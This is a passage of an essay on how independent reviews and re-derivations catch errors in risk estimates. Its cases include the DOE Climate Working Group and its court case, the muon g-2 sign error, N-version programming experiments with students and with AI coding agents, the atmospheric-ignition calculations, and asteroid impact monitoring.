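Scott Pruitt, then head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), took up the proposal. Critics feared it would give undue prominence to a few experts who disagreed with most of their colleagues. The Heartland Institute, a think tank that promotes doubts about climate science, sent the agency a list of suggested members, including Koonin, John Christy, Judith Curry and Roy Spencer. The White House chief of staff, John Kelly, vetoed the exercise because he expected it to go badly. After the 2024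 election, Koonin described a possible revival with four or five researchers on each side.

For the exercise that followed, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, personally recruited those four and the economist Ross McKitrick in March 2025 as the Climate Working Group. All five had long questioned mainstream findings about climate change or the case for regulating emissions, so the exercise had only one side. Christy and Spencer had also collaborated for years on satellite data, which made shared errors more likely. According to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Mandamus Relief* (2025), Koonin has said he is a personal friend of Wright.

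The EPA had just announced that it would reconsider its endangerment finding, the 2009 determination that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Much of US climate policy depends on that finding. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes officials' descriptions of the task from emails that the Energy Department later had to release. On 19 April, an official asked the group in neutral terms for "an update on the science relevant to the EPA’s endangerment determination". Five days later, the members learned that the EPA would wait for their work and include it in its rulemaking, and that they would soon face a rushed deadline. A report that confirmed the finding would have been of little use to an agency that wanted to repeal it.

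The group finished its report in May. It concluded that warming might do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that aggressive measures against warming could do more harm than good. The department kept the group's existence secret until 29 July, when it published the report. The EPA proposed the repeal the same day and cited the report 22 times.

More than 85 scientists replied with a 459-page document that called the report biased and full of errors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). Parenteau and Orford add that researchers whose work the group had cited found over a hundred mischaracterisations and false statements. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, also reviewed the evidence and concluded that the case linking emissions to public harm had grown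 stronger since 2009, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*.

The group and its sponsor answered their critics. In a foreword that Curry quotes in *New Climate Assessment Report from US DOE* (2025), Wright described the members as diverse and independent, and he invited public comment on their draft. The members had agreed to write it only if no official would edit the text. Connecticut Public (2025) reported that Wright told an audience he wanted people who disagree to "argue it out". Koonin said in Pielke's *DOE Climate Working Group RIP* that the draft was forcing supporters of the consensus to engage more seriously with their critics. The American Meteorological Society also criticised the report, and Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, called its statement pathetic and unrepresentative of its members. According to E&E News' *Disbanded DOE climate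 group vows to continue work*, she blamed the legal trouble on the department's paperwork and said the group would answer the hundreds of public comments.

Five people who agree with each other can still write an honest critique, and the ban on editing protected their text, but not the choice of authors or subject. The invitation to comment came on the day the EPA used the draft, so outside criticism could not improve the report before the agency cited it. Under Koonin's 2017 plan, a blue team would have replied as part of the exercise, so the working group is poor evidence of how well that plan would have worked.

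### What the court declared

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Plaintiffs' Brief on Remedies* (2026) lists what the act and its regulations require of any outside committee that advises a federal agency. One requirement is that the membership be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the committee's functions.

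| What the law demands | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| A public notice and a charter before the committee meets | The department issued neither |
| A written plan for balanced membership and a broad search for candidates | Wright called five people he had already chosen |
| Provisions to stop the appointing official or special interests from improperly influencing the advice | The department agreed not to edit the text, but set the topic and passed on the EPA's deadlines |
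| Meetings open to the public | The group held at least 18 in secret |
| Records open to the public | The department released them under a court order |

Wright dissolved the group on 3 September, the day before the government's reply to the court was due. The government then argued that the case was moot and that, in any event, the act did not apply to people who had only met to exchange facts with an official. Judge William Young rejected the second argument on 17 September. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Secret Group That Wrote “Climate Science Report” is Not Exempt* (2025) quotes him as writing that calling the report a mere review of the literature "borders on sophistry".

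The government never defended the group's balance in court, and in December it stopped resisting the claims against the Energy Department. *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* (Clark, 2025) reports that the government's lawyer told Young there were "really no concessions", but that the government was not contesting the merits of those claims. It also kept its right to appeal. Young replied that he would think it unfair if the government later complained that he had never considered whether the group was representative.

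According to the summary in the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, Young declared in his four-page judgment of 30 January 2026 that the working group was not exempt from the act, and that the release of the records had remedied the plaintiffs' lack of information. He dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken this law. He wrote that the violations were "now established as a matter of law". The plaintiffs had also asked for separate declarations that the group was unbalanced and improperly influenced, but the summary lists neither. By the Energy Department's account, he refused to order the department to take the report offline or stop using it. The case concerned procedure, and the judgment settles no question of climate science.

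The EPA went ahead with the repeal, but it stated in a footnote to the final rule that it would not rely on the red team or its report. It based the repeal on its reading of the statute instead. Meanwhile, the administration had dismissed everyone working on the next National Climate Assessment, the government's main review of the subject. Curry said in December 2025 that officials had contacted the red team about writing the assessment, the kind of document Koonin had wanted a red team to criticise, and that she expected all five members to take part.

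### Safeguards and their limits

Disclosure lets readers discount a panel's unanimity, but it does not make the panel less biased. Team B admitted its one-sided membership in writing, and its conclusions still influenced the American debate about Soviet power. Disclosure also has to come early enough for people to use it. The Energy Department had until 22 December 2025 to hand over its records, months after the plaintiffs had submitted their comments on the proposed repeal. Other facts may matter more than the members' backgrounds. In the Nimrod case, the customer most needed to know how many hazards BAE had left open.

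A neutral question is easy to write and to get around, since the working group's instructions would have passed almost any test of neutral wording. It helps more if the commissioning body also says beforehand what it will do if the answer is unwelcome, and promises to publish the answer whatever it is.

An early review makes it easier to stop a project. But early reviewers know less about the design, and some dangers are introduced later, as happened when in-flight refuelling was added to the Nimrod. Another review is therefore needed whenever the design or its use changes.

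Balance is the most disputed safeguard. If nearly all specialists agree, a panel with equal numbers on each side can make a weak view look as strong as the majority's. Andrew Dessler, the atmospheric scientist who coordinated the reply to the working group, told NPR in a statement that such debates can "muddy the waters" when one side ignores decades of solid evidence. He contrasted the department's report with those of the United Nations' climate panel, which draw on hundreds of scientists and go through several rounds of review. Weak arguments also take a lot of work to answer. Five people wrote the department's report in a few months, and more than 85 wrote the rebuttal.

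Dessler's objection is a good one if readers treat seats as votes. Where specialists divide 90 to 10, an evenly split panel overstates the minority's share fivefold. But a panel that mirrors the field can understate it, because five specialists drawn at random would include nobody from the minority 59% of the time. The US law requires a fair balance for the committee's purpose, not equal numbers. However, the agency writes the first draft of the plan, including which points of view count, even if it wants a particular answer.

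A minority needs a chance to make its case, and the others must be obliged to answer it, but it does not need half the seats. Kent and Wagner had no seats on the Brookhaven panel, yet it accepted their objection about short-lived strangelets. When a dispute is about how to weigh uncertain evidence, a panel can report roughly how many specialists hold each view and why, so that readers do not have to guess from who sits on the panel.

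## Why deriving a result again catches more than checking it

A balanced panel with neutral instructions can still approve a wrong number if its members only read through the derivation. A checker follows the author's steps from the same starting point, using the author's model and notation and often the author's software. This can reveal a line that does not follow from the one before, but it is much less likely to reveal something the author left out, because an omission does not appear on the page. Someone who derives the result again has to decide independently what to include. If the two results differ, reviewers know there is a discrepancy to explain, even before they know its cause.

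Checking a result can look like deriving it again. The Brookhaven panel did a new calculation of the rate of head-on collisions in space, but it was a check because it followed the CERN group's model.

### What checkers miss

Spreadsheets and software provide useful measurements of checking because researchers can plant errors in them and count how many an inspector finds. A spreadsheet, like much of a risk estimate, is a chain of small calculations. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use.

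In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet containing eight planted errors, and took care to stop them from rushing. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that lone inspectors of software find 40 to 60% of errors, and that groups find 70 to 80%. People get 95 to 98% of formulas right when they write them, so the same people would probably do much better at writing formulas than at inspecting them. Even so, in *Spreadsheet Errors*, Panko (2000) considered cell-by-cell inspection the only technique yet shown to be effective.

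Inspectors do about as well with errors that nobody planted. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), people found 54 of 97 errors that developers had made while building spreadsheets. Two commercial-style checking programs flagged almost none. Both the people and the programs did slightly better on slips in carrying out a plan than on mistakes in the plan itself. A planning mistake happens in the developer's head and may leave no trace in the spreadsheet.

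The detection rate therefore depends on the type of error, as it does in proofreading. According to *Thinking is Bad*, readers catch 85 to 95% of misspellings that produce a non-word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that produce another real word. An error is harder to see when the result still looks like something the author could have meant.

A detection rate of 60% may well be too high an estimate for safety reviews. The experts who read them may be better inspectors than students, but the errors that matter most tend to be plausible assumptions, which are harder to see than simple slips.

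### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose a derivation has a 1% chance of containing an error, and a checker catches 60% of errors and never raises a false alarm. If the checker finds nothing, the chance of an error falls to about 0.4%.

Now suppose that a second group derives the result again instead. Its derivation also has a 1% chance of error, its errors are unrelated to the first group's, and two wrong results have a one-in-ten chance of matching. Both groups will be wrong one time in 10,000, and wrong with the same answer one time in 100,000. If the two results agree, the chance that they are wrong is about 0.001%, which is 1/400 of the chance after the check.

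Nearly all of that advantage disappears if the groups share a source of error. Suppose that 0.2 percentage points of each group's 1% chance of error come from a wrong constant in a handbook that both use. Their agreement then leaves a 0.2% chance that both made the same mistake. A third and a fourth derivation from the same handbook would not reduce that chance.

The last column of the table applies Ord and colleagues' formula to these figures, using their illustrative guess that the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 if the argument is flawed.

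| Result of the review | Remaining chance of error | Risk from a flawed argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 1% | 10 in a million |
| One clean check | 0.4% | 4 in a million |
| Two clean checks, if the checkers' misses are unrelated | 0.16% | 1.6 in a million |
| Two derivations agree, no shared error | 0.001% | 0.01 in a million |
| Two derivations agree, 0.2 points shared | 0.2% | 2 in a million |
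| Two derivations agree, 0.5 points shared | 0.5% | 5 in a million |

More derivations therefore cannot remove the error they all share. Someone with money for a third derivation would do better to spend it on finding out what the first two have in common. Adding checkers has a similar limit, because some errors are invisible to anyone who follows the original path. If the two groups share more than 0.4 of the one percentage point, a single good check is better than a second derivation.

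### A sign error that survived several rechecks

One case from particle physics is unusually well documented because the people who made the mistake published accounts of how it happened. In early 2001, physicists at Brookhaven reported a new measurement of the magnetic moment of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. It differed from the theoretical prediction by 2.6 standard deviations, a gap that Physics World's *Uncertainty over muon result* equates to a 1% chance of a statistical fluke. Many physicists hoped the gap was a sign of undiscovered particles.

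The prediction is a sum of many terms. One small term comes from light scattering off light through short-lived particles called pions. Three groups had calculated it as −55.6 × 10⁻¹¹. The size was right, but the sign should have been positive.

Knecht and Nyffeler (2001), in *Hadronic light-by-light corrections to the muon g-2*, derived the term again, using more exact formulas, less numerical approximation and a different algebra program. With the earlier groups' model of the pion, they got a term of the same size but the opposite sign. They could not find the mistake in the work of one of those groups, led by Toichiro Kinoshita, because its papers gave too few intermediate steps. To test their own sign another way, they and their colleagues calculated the leading part of the term by a largely different method in *Hadronic Light-By-Light Scattering Contribution to the Muon g-2*, and again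 found a positive sign.

In *Comment on the sign of the pseudoscalar pole contribution to the muon*, Hayakawa and Kinoshita report that they next repeated the four steps of their original calculation and got the minus sign again. They then ran the Marseille group's formula through their own numerical program and got a plus sign, so the error had to be in the algebra before the numerical step. When they redid the Marseille algebra with FORM, their usual program, the sign came out opposite to the published one. They also extracted the magnetic moment in two ways, and both gave the same wrong answer because FORM did the algebra each time.

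Finally they tested FORM on an identity whose correct value is −24, and it returned +24. The program was working as designed, but it defined one mathematical object by a convention that Hayakawa and Kinoshita had overlooked. Physics Today's *Correcting a Correction Weakens a Whiff of Supersymmetry* (2002) explains that Kinoshita had long used FORM for calculations in which this convention caused no trouble. His past success with the program therefore didn't show that he was using it correctly here.

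Another of the groups, Bijnens, Pallante and Prades, had taken what looks like a better precaution. *Comment on the Pion Pole Part of the Light-by-Light Contribution* reports that they calculated every contribution twice, independently within their collaboration, and compared the results. Both calculations had the correct sign on paper, but in both, someone made the same sign mistake when entering an overall factor into the program that did the final integration. Because the two calculations agreed with each other and with previously known results, the group saw "no reason to doubt" them.

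So the two groups had reached the same wrong answer through unrelated mistakes. This is less of a coincidence than it seems. A sign can be wrong in only one way, so two wrong signs always match, whereas two wrong results in the arithmetic above had a one-in-ten chance of matching. Even so, unrelated errors at a rate of 1% would rarely produce such an agreement, so expectation bias probably contributed.

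Kinoshita and two colleagues had published the correct, positive sign in 1985, but only because the FORM mistake and a second sign error in their calculation cancelled. Kinoshita's group corrected the second error in 1995, which made the final answer wrong. A perfect re-derivation in 1985 would have confirmed the published sign and left both mistakes in place, whereas a thorough check could have found them.

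With the correct sign, the gap between theory and experiment shrank from 2.6 to 1.6 standard deviations. *Physics Today* focused on Hayakawa and Kinoshita in its first report of the episode. Two months later, its *Correction* (2002) acknowledged that the Marseille group had discovered the error first. Both contributions were necessary, because the new derivation revealed that something was wrong and the original authors then located the error by going back through their own steps.

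Mistakes of this kind have gone unnoticed in software in other fields too. Ord and colleagues mention five prominent papers on protein structure that had to be retracted because a data-processing mistake had turned the molecules into their mirror images.

### Disagreement without a mistake

Two groups can also disagree even when neither has made a mistake. The size of the pion term depends on how a pion interacts with two photons, which experiments had measured only in part, so theorists had to model the rest. Knecht and Nyffeler tried several models. In units of 10⁻¹⁰, one gave 5.6 and another gave 7.3. A third, which they preferred, gave between 5.3 and 6.3, depending on a poorly measured quantity. They settled on 5.8, with an uncertainty of 1.0.

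If one group had used only the first model and another only the second, their results would have differed by 30% without an algebra error in either, and a checker could have approved both papers. Someone who read only one of the papers could not have seen how much the choice of model mattered.

The differences can be far larger when the subject is a rare disaster. Suppose one group puts a risk at one in a billion and another, with an equally defensible model, puts it at one in a million. The average, about one in two million, has no more support than either estimate. Comparing the estimates is useful because it shows that the answer depends on a choice the first report may not have mentioned. The groups can then list the assumptions they disagree on and identify which ones more research could settle.

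### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The muon groups worked on their problem over many years and could read each other's papers. A controlled experiment can keep people apart and measure how often they still make the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reports one that Knight and Leveson ran in the 1980s. They ran it because engineers had begun to rely on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system acts on the majority's output. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Predictions that the technique would make systems extremely reliable assumed that the programs would fail independently.

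Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could use any reference books but could not discuss the project with each other. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million randomly generated cases and compared the outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program.

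Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million cases, at least two programs failed together, and on two cases eight of them did. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*

About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved students from both universities, so a common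 teacher did not explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with others.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found cases in which programs failed on the same inputs because of apparently different logical errors. Some inputs are special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of a solution. Two groups using different methods in a safety review may likewise go wrong in the same unusual conditions, and a catastrophe is likely to involve such conditions.

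The experiment's results are more encouraging for independent work than its reputation as a defeat suggests. The average program failed on about 702 of the million cases. By calculation from the published counts, an average pair of programs failed together on about 13, compared with fewer than 0.4 if their failures had been independent. Comparing two programs would therefore have exposed about 98% of an average program's failures, and possibly more, since two programs that fail on the same input may still give different outputs. But the comparison could not deliver the enormous gain in reliability that comes from multiplying two small probabilities, which is needed to show that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance.

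### The dispute over the experiment

The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. They said Knight and Leveson had measured a casual classroom exercise, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles, six teams removed 82 faults before their programs were accepted, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

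Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that identical faults are the wrong thing to count. A comparison between programs fails when they go wrong on the same input, whatever the cause, and they found no sign that the UCLA study had tested whether this happened more often than chance would predict. They also pointed out that testing after acceptance uncovered five more faults in that study, two of them identical. The numbers are tiny, but they fit Knight and Leveson's suggestion that ordinary testing removes individual slips and leaves shared misconceptions behind. Whoever designs the tests may well have the same misconception as the programmers.

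The critics were right that students writing a few hundred lines of code are a poor substitute for professionals building an aircraft. Knight and Leveson agreed, but replied that all the university experiments had this weakness, including their critics' own. The best evidence for Knight and Leveson's position is a separate NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. It also led to the conclusion that failures were not independent.

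Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics attributed to them. They rejected the hypothesis that separately written versions of a program fail independently, but only for one task. They objected to using N-version programming, the practice of writing several versions, as proof of extreme reliability, but did not say it was useless. US aviation regulators expected a critical system on an airliner to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, and nobody had demonstrated that N-version programming could achieve this.

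Their reply also describes a trade-off that applies to any repeated derivation. Making two groups' steps more similar makes disagreements easier to locate but less likely to occur. The UCLA programs compared intermediate results as well as final ones, which made it easier to see where two versions diverged. They could do this only because a 64-page specification set which intermediate values all the teams had to calculate, and often which algorithms they had to use.

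### AI systems as a second group

A second team used to cost about as much as the first, so re-derivation was rare. AI systems can now produce extra versions cheaply, but those versions are not necessarily independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents that write and test software. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and went on to the million cases.

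| Measure | Knight and Leveson: students | Ron and colleagues: AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Such cases expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures for a majority vote of three programs | about 40 | 131 |

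The AI programs were better individually, but voting helped them much less. Most of the fall from 387 to 131 came from outvoting one bad program, which caused more than half of all the failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. The students also had one very bad program, but without it their programs still averaged about 358 failures, about nine times their figure for a vote of three. If the AI programs had failed independently, an average trio would have failed about 0.3 times in a million cases.

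Using a variety of tools did not prevent this. In 210 pairs, both programs failed at least once, and in 121 of those they failed on exactly the same inputs. The programs in 87 of those 121 pairs came from different agents. Most of the failures had the same cause. Two parts of the specification require checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues note that the models share training text and that some belong to the same families, either of which could lead to similar errors.

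Some of the recorded failures were not clearly mistakes. Programs from one of Google's models measured an angle the other way round from the reference program. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different answers when the computer compares rounded numbers. Comparing the programs therefore revealed what Ron and colleagues consider an ambiguity in the specification.

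This is one experiment on one programming task, with models that newer ones have since overtaken, but it is still a good reason not to count agreement among several companies' models as several independent confirmations. All 11 of the OpenAI Codex programs that entered the main test completed it without a failure, so anyone who had known which agent to trust would have done better with one of its programs than with an average vote. Nobody could have known that beforehand without a reference program to check against, and risk estimates have no equivalent reference.

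Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. If someone asks ten systems to derive a risk estimate from the original question, and nine give similar answers while one gives a very different one, the difference is an easy lead to follow. The systems must not see the report under review, because a model that has been given the report, or learned its contents in training, is likely to reproduce its assumptions, and is then checking the result rather than deriving it again.

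### What a proof checker can settle

Computers can also remove much of the human weakness in checking. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows from the stated premises by fixed rules, and it applies those rules as strictly to the hundredth line as to the first. A derivation that passes has no calculation errors, unless the checker has a bug or the formal version of the argument differs from what the author meant.

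But a proof checker takes the premises as given. A formal version of the CERN group's limit on strangelets would have listed the strangelets' long life as a premise, and it would have passed. In the muon case, a formal derivation would have needed an explicit definition of the object that caused the trouble in FORM, so it would probably have exposed that mistake. But it could not have shown which model of the pion to use.

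Suppose that in the earlier example of a derivation with a 1% chance of error, 0.6 percentage points come from the calculations and 0.4 from the theory and the model. A perfect proof checker then leaves a 0.4% chance of error, the same as with the human checker who catches 60% of all errors. Using a proof checker also requires the author to write down every premise, and a critic can find a bad assumption more easily in a list than in the middle of an argument.

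### When checking is the better use of effort

It makes sense to check first, because a second derivation can take as much work as the original, while a check may take a few days. A reader could find a wrong unit in an afternoon, before anyone pays another group to build a new model. Checking is also the better choice if the only other group available would use the same data, software and textbooks, because the two derivations would then share most of their errors.

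A second derivation cannot catch some errors. Kent pointed out that the CERN group had misread its own limit, and another group could have derived the same limit correctly and misread it in the same way. To find this mistake, somebody had to read the conclusion and ask whether it followed. Errors that cancel, like those in the 1985 muon calculation, also call for a check, especially if others will reuse the intermediate steps.

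When two derivations disagree, checking is still needed to find the error. Hayakawa and Kinoshita found their mistake by feeding the Marseille group's formulas into their own programs one stage at a time until the signs differed. They could do this because the group had published its intermediate formulas. Such a search is much harder when a safety review gives only its final probability.

People who commission a second derivation should not rely on separation alone to make it independent. Knight and Leveson's students were up to 3,000 miles apart and still made the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers look for causes that could make several components fail together, then change the design to remove them. For a risk estimate, the equivalent is to list what the first group relied on, including its data, software, main assumptions and standard references, and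 require the second group to replace as much of it as possible. The second group should also not learn the first group's answer until it has written down its own. Bijnens and colleagues did their work twice, but they already knew what sign to expect.

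## Catastrophic-risk calculations that other groups repeated

Outside particle physics, scientists have repeated three well-known calculations about catastrophe: whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, whether a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, and how much a nuclear war would cool the climate. The scientists who repeated the ignition calculation agreed, but most of them belonged to one small group. Asteroid specialists compare their results every day and can often explain the differences. Scientists who study nuclear winter have disagreed for four decades.

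### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) traces the fear of igniting the atmosphere to 1942, when the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a fission bomb might make light nuclei in the air and water fuse. If fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, dismissed the idea at once, but others took it more seriously. In a 1991 interview printed in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, whose calculations settled it.

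The surviving calculation is in the Los Alamos report LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. The report is dated August 1946, more than a year after the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945. Popular accounts often misdate it to six months before the test. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an unpublished report in 1943, but it is unclear how closely the reasoning before Trinity resembled that of LA-602.

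LA-602 compares the rate at which heated air gains energy from fusion with the rate at which it loses energy through radiation. For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region of air must produce more energy than it loses. The energy comes mainly from fusion between nitrogen nuclei, since oxygen and argon are much more stable. The air loses energy because electrons in a hot gas radiate when they pass close to nuclei, and air is so transparent that the radiation escapes. The safety factor is the ratio of losses to gains. If it stays above one, the air cools faster than the reactions can heat it.

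Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so Konopinski and his colleagues deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that two nuclei react practically whenever they touch, and that all the energy stays where the reaction releases it. They gave a nitrogen nucleus a target area about 16 times the highest value that experimenters had found for its reactions with neutrons or helium nuclei. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the temperature rose. Near 10 million electronvolts, or more than 100 billion degrees, losses were only about twice the gains.

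A second argument was that no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. A small hot region would lose its energy to the cold air around it, so the reaction would need a sphere with a radius of perhaps 57 metres, containing about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. Even if all the energy went into the air, heating that sphere would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material. LA-602 puts the usable share of the energy at 1% at most. The Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a larger fireball, the radiation would also take extra energy from the electrons as it escaped, which would quench the reaction.

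LA-602 ends less confidently, perhaps because it was secret. It leaves open a distant possibility that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself, and calls for further work because the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis. However, it makes the worst-case assumption that nitrogen is about as reactive as a nucleus of its size can be, so nitrogen could hardly have proved more reactive than expected, as lithium-7 later did in the Castle Bravo test.

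### Three in a million

Many accounts say that Manhattan Project scientists put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* traces the figure to a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck about a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led the project's Metallurgical Laboratory. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less.

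So three in a million was originally a limit on acceptable risk, and Buck reported it at least 14 years after the event. Bethe denied in 1976 that there had ever been such a probability, and said ignition was "simply impossible". AI Impacts thinks Compton probably set this limit, because he never disputed the article in the three years before he died. That is weak evidence, since people often don't correct errors in magazine articles.

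LA-602 does not contain a probability either, and its safety factor cannot be converted into one. A factor of two means that the losses would be twice the gains if the assumptions hold, but the chance of ignition depends on the probability that an assumption is badly wrong. If the risk had really been three in a million, the expected number of deaths would have been about 7,000, based on the 1945 world population of 2.3 billion.

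### Who reworked the ignition problem

In March 1946, Bethe published a short article on whether air or water could explode. That month the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman, an expert on high pressures, wrote to him about the coming underwater test. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but said that to an outsider the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley raised the alarm again in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and asked for someone to redo the calculations on a modern computer. Bethe and others rejected his argument, but his request seems to have led to a new study.

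Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published that study in 1979. They worked out what conditions a spreading nuclear detonation would need, both when the radiation escapes and when it is about as hot as the gas. They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain one under any circumstances. For a detonation to spread through an ocean, the water would have to contain 20 times as much deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as real oceans do, and it would take a 20-million-megaton bomb to start it.

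This is much more informative than another check of LA-602 would be, because it shows how far the real world is from the danger and covers more generally the kinds of burning that the earlier report left open. The people involved were less independent than the method. Wood was a protégé of Teller, who co-wrote LA-602, and Bethe had run the division where the original work was done. They all relied on the same physics of radiation and expected the same answer.

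The weapons programme itself provided better evidence, because bomb designers found it very hard to start fusion even in fuel chosen for the purpose. If it had been easy, they could have found that out without destroying anything. The atmosphere's survival through hundreds of tests proves little, as with the Earth's survival and vacuum decay, because no one would be left to observe the alternative.

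None of the published work could affect the decision to go ahead with Trinity. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be for a hydrogen bomb, because the conclusions had depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.

### A false alarm in 1998

Brian Marsden directed the Minor Planet Center, which collects the world's observations of asteroids. On 11 March 1998 he announced that 1997 XF11, an asteroid over a kilometre wide, would pass very close to the Earth in October 2028. He told the press that a collision was "not entirely out of the question", and the story made headlines around the world.

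According to Chapman (1998), in *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998*, Marsden's result had received little checking before the announcement. Marsden normally kept new observations for a month to analyse them before passing them on, so nobody else could make the calculation from the full set. He had not shown his result to colleagues elsewhere. He released the data within hours of the announcement. Within hours of the release, Paul Chodas and Don Yeomans in California and Karri Muinonen in Helsinki found that the chance of an impact in 2028 was practically zero.

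Chodas and Yeomans (1998), in *Could Asteroid 1997 XF11 Collide with Earth?*, explain why. Astronomers had followed the asteroid for only 88 days, so they could not say exactly where along its orbit it would be 30 years later, but they knew the orbit's sideways position far better. On a plane facing the asteroid's approach, its possible positions formed an ellipse more than a thousand times as long as it was wide. The length made the miss distance hard to predict, but the ellipse was so narrow that its nearest edge lay about 28,000 kilometres from Earth, more than four times Earth's radius.

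The next day, astronomers found images of the asteroid from 1990, which changed the predicted miss distance to about 980,000 kilometres. The data available before this discovery were enough to rule out an impact in 2028. But Marsden cited the 1990 images when he withdrew the warning, and many people concluded that new data had removed a real danger.

Marsden later defended himself in *1997 XF11* (Marsden, 1999). He accepted that a collision in 2028 had been impossible under normal circumstances, but argued that a close pass that year could have changed the asteroid's orbit and brought it back towards Earth. His unfinished calculations showed possible impacts in 2037 and 2040, with a chance of up to about one in 100,000, and only the 1990 images excluded these. If he was right, the people who corrected him had ruled out the 2028 collision that everyone was asking about, but had not shown by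 that alone that the asteroid was safe.

### From a committee to a second system

Astronomers first tried to prevent another false alarm by reviewing predictions before publication. Under the International Astronomical Union's *Position Statement* (2001), anyone who predicted a serious impact risk could send the data and calculations to five named specialists, who would normally reply within 72 hours. The review was voluntary and confidential. Chodas, Yeomans and Muinonen were among the five.

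The committee did not remain the main safeguard for long. Engvold (2007), *The IAU Role*, records a discussion of the reasons. Alan Harris said the committee had backfired because it evaluated possible collisions essentially in secret. Giovanni Valsecchi, one of the five reviewers, said it had been necessary only while a single group was calculating impact risks. The University of Pisa group started its monitoring service in 1999, and by 2002 the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California was running a second system, Sentry. Andrea Milani of the Pisa group said the second system had solved the problem of verification and relieved a lot of stress for the team that had previously worked alone.

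The two groups agreed to confirm each other's results before publishing any above −2 on the Palermo scale, a logarithmic scale that compares a predicted impact with the background risk from all objects of similar size. Zero means the two risks are equal, and −2 means the predicted impact is a hundredth as likely. Milani said they posted a confirmed result within minutes. The main delay was the nine-hour time difference, because both teams had to be in their offices at the same time.

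The European Space Agency (ESA) added a third system, now called Aegis, in 2020. Fenucci, Faggioli and colleagues (2024), in *The Aegis Orbit Determination and Impact Monitoring System*, call its results completely independent of those from the other two. This seems too strong, because a company that grew out of the Pisa group wrote the software, which follows a method similar to Pisa's. The developers then compared it with Pisa's programs for about two years and put it into service only when the results agreed well enough. Agreement between Aegis and Pisa is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either of them and Sentry, which now searches for impacts in a different way.

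All three systems also use observations from the Minor Planet Center, and ESA and JPL make nearly the same statistical assumptions about how accurate these are. A bad measurement could therefore skew all three results. The centres can detect one by checking which observations fit the orbit poorly, but they might not notice it by comparing their final probabilities.

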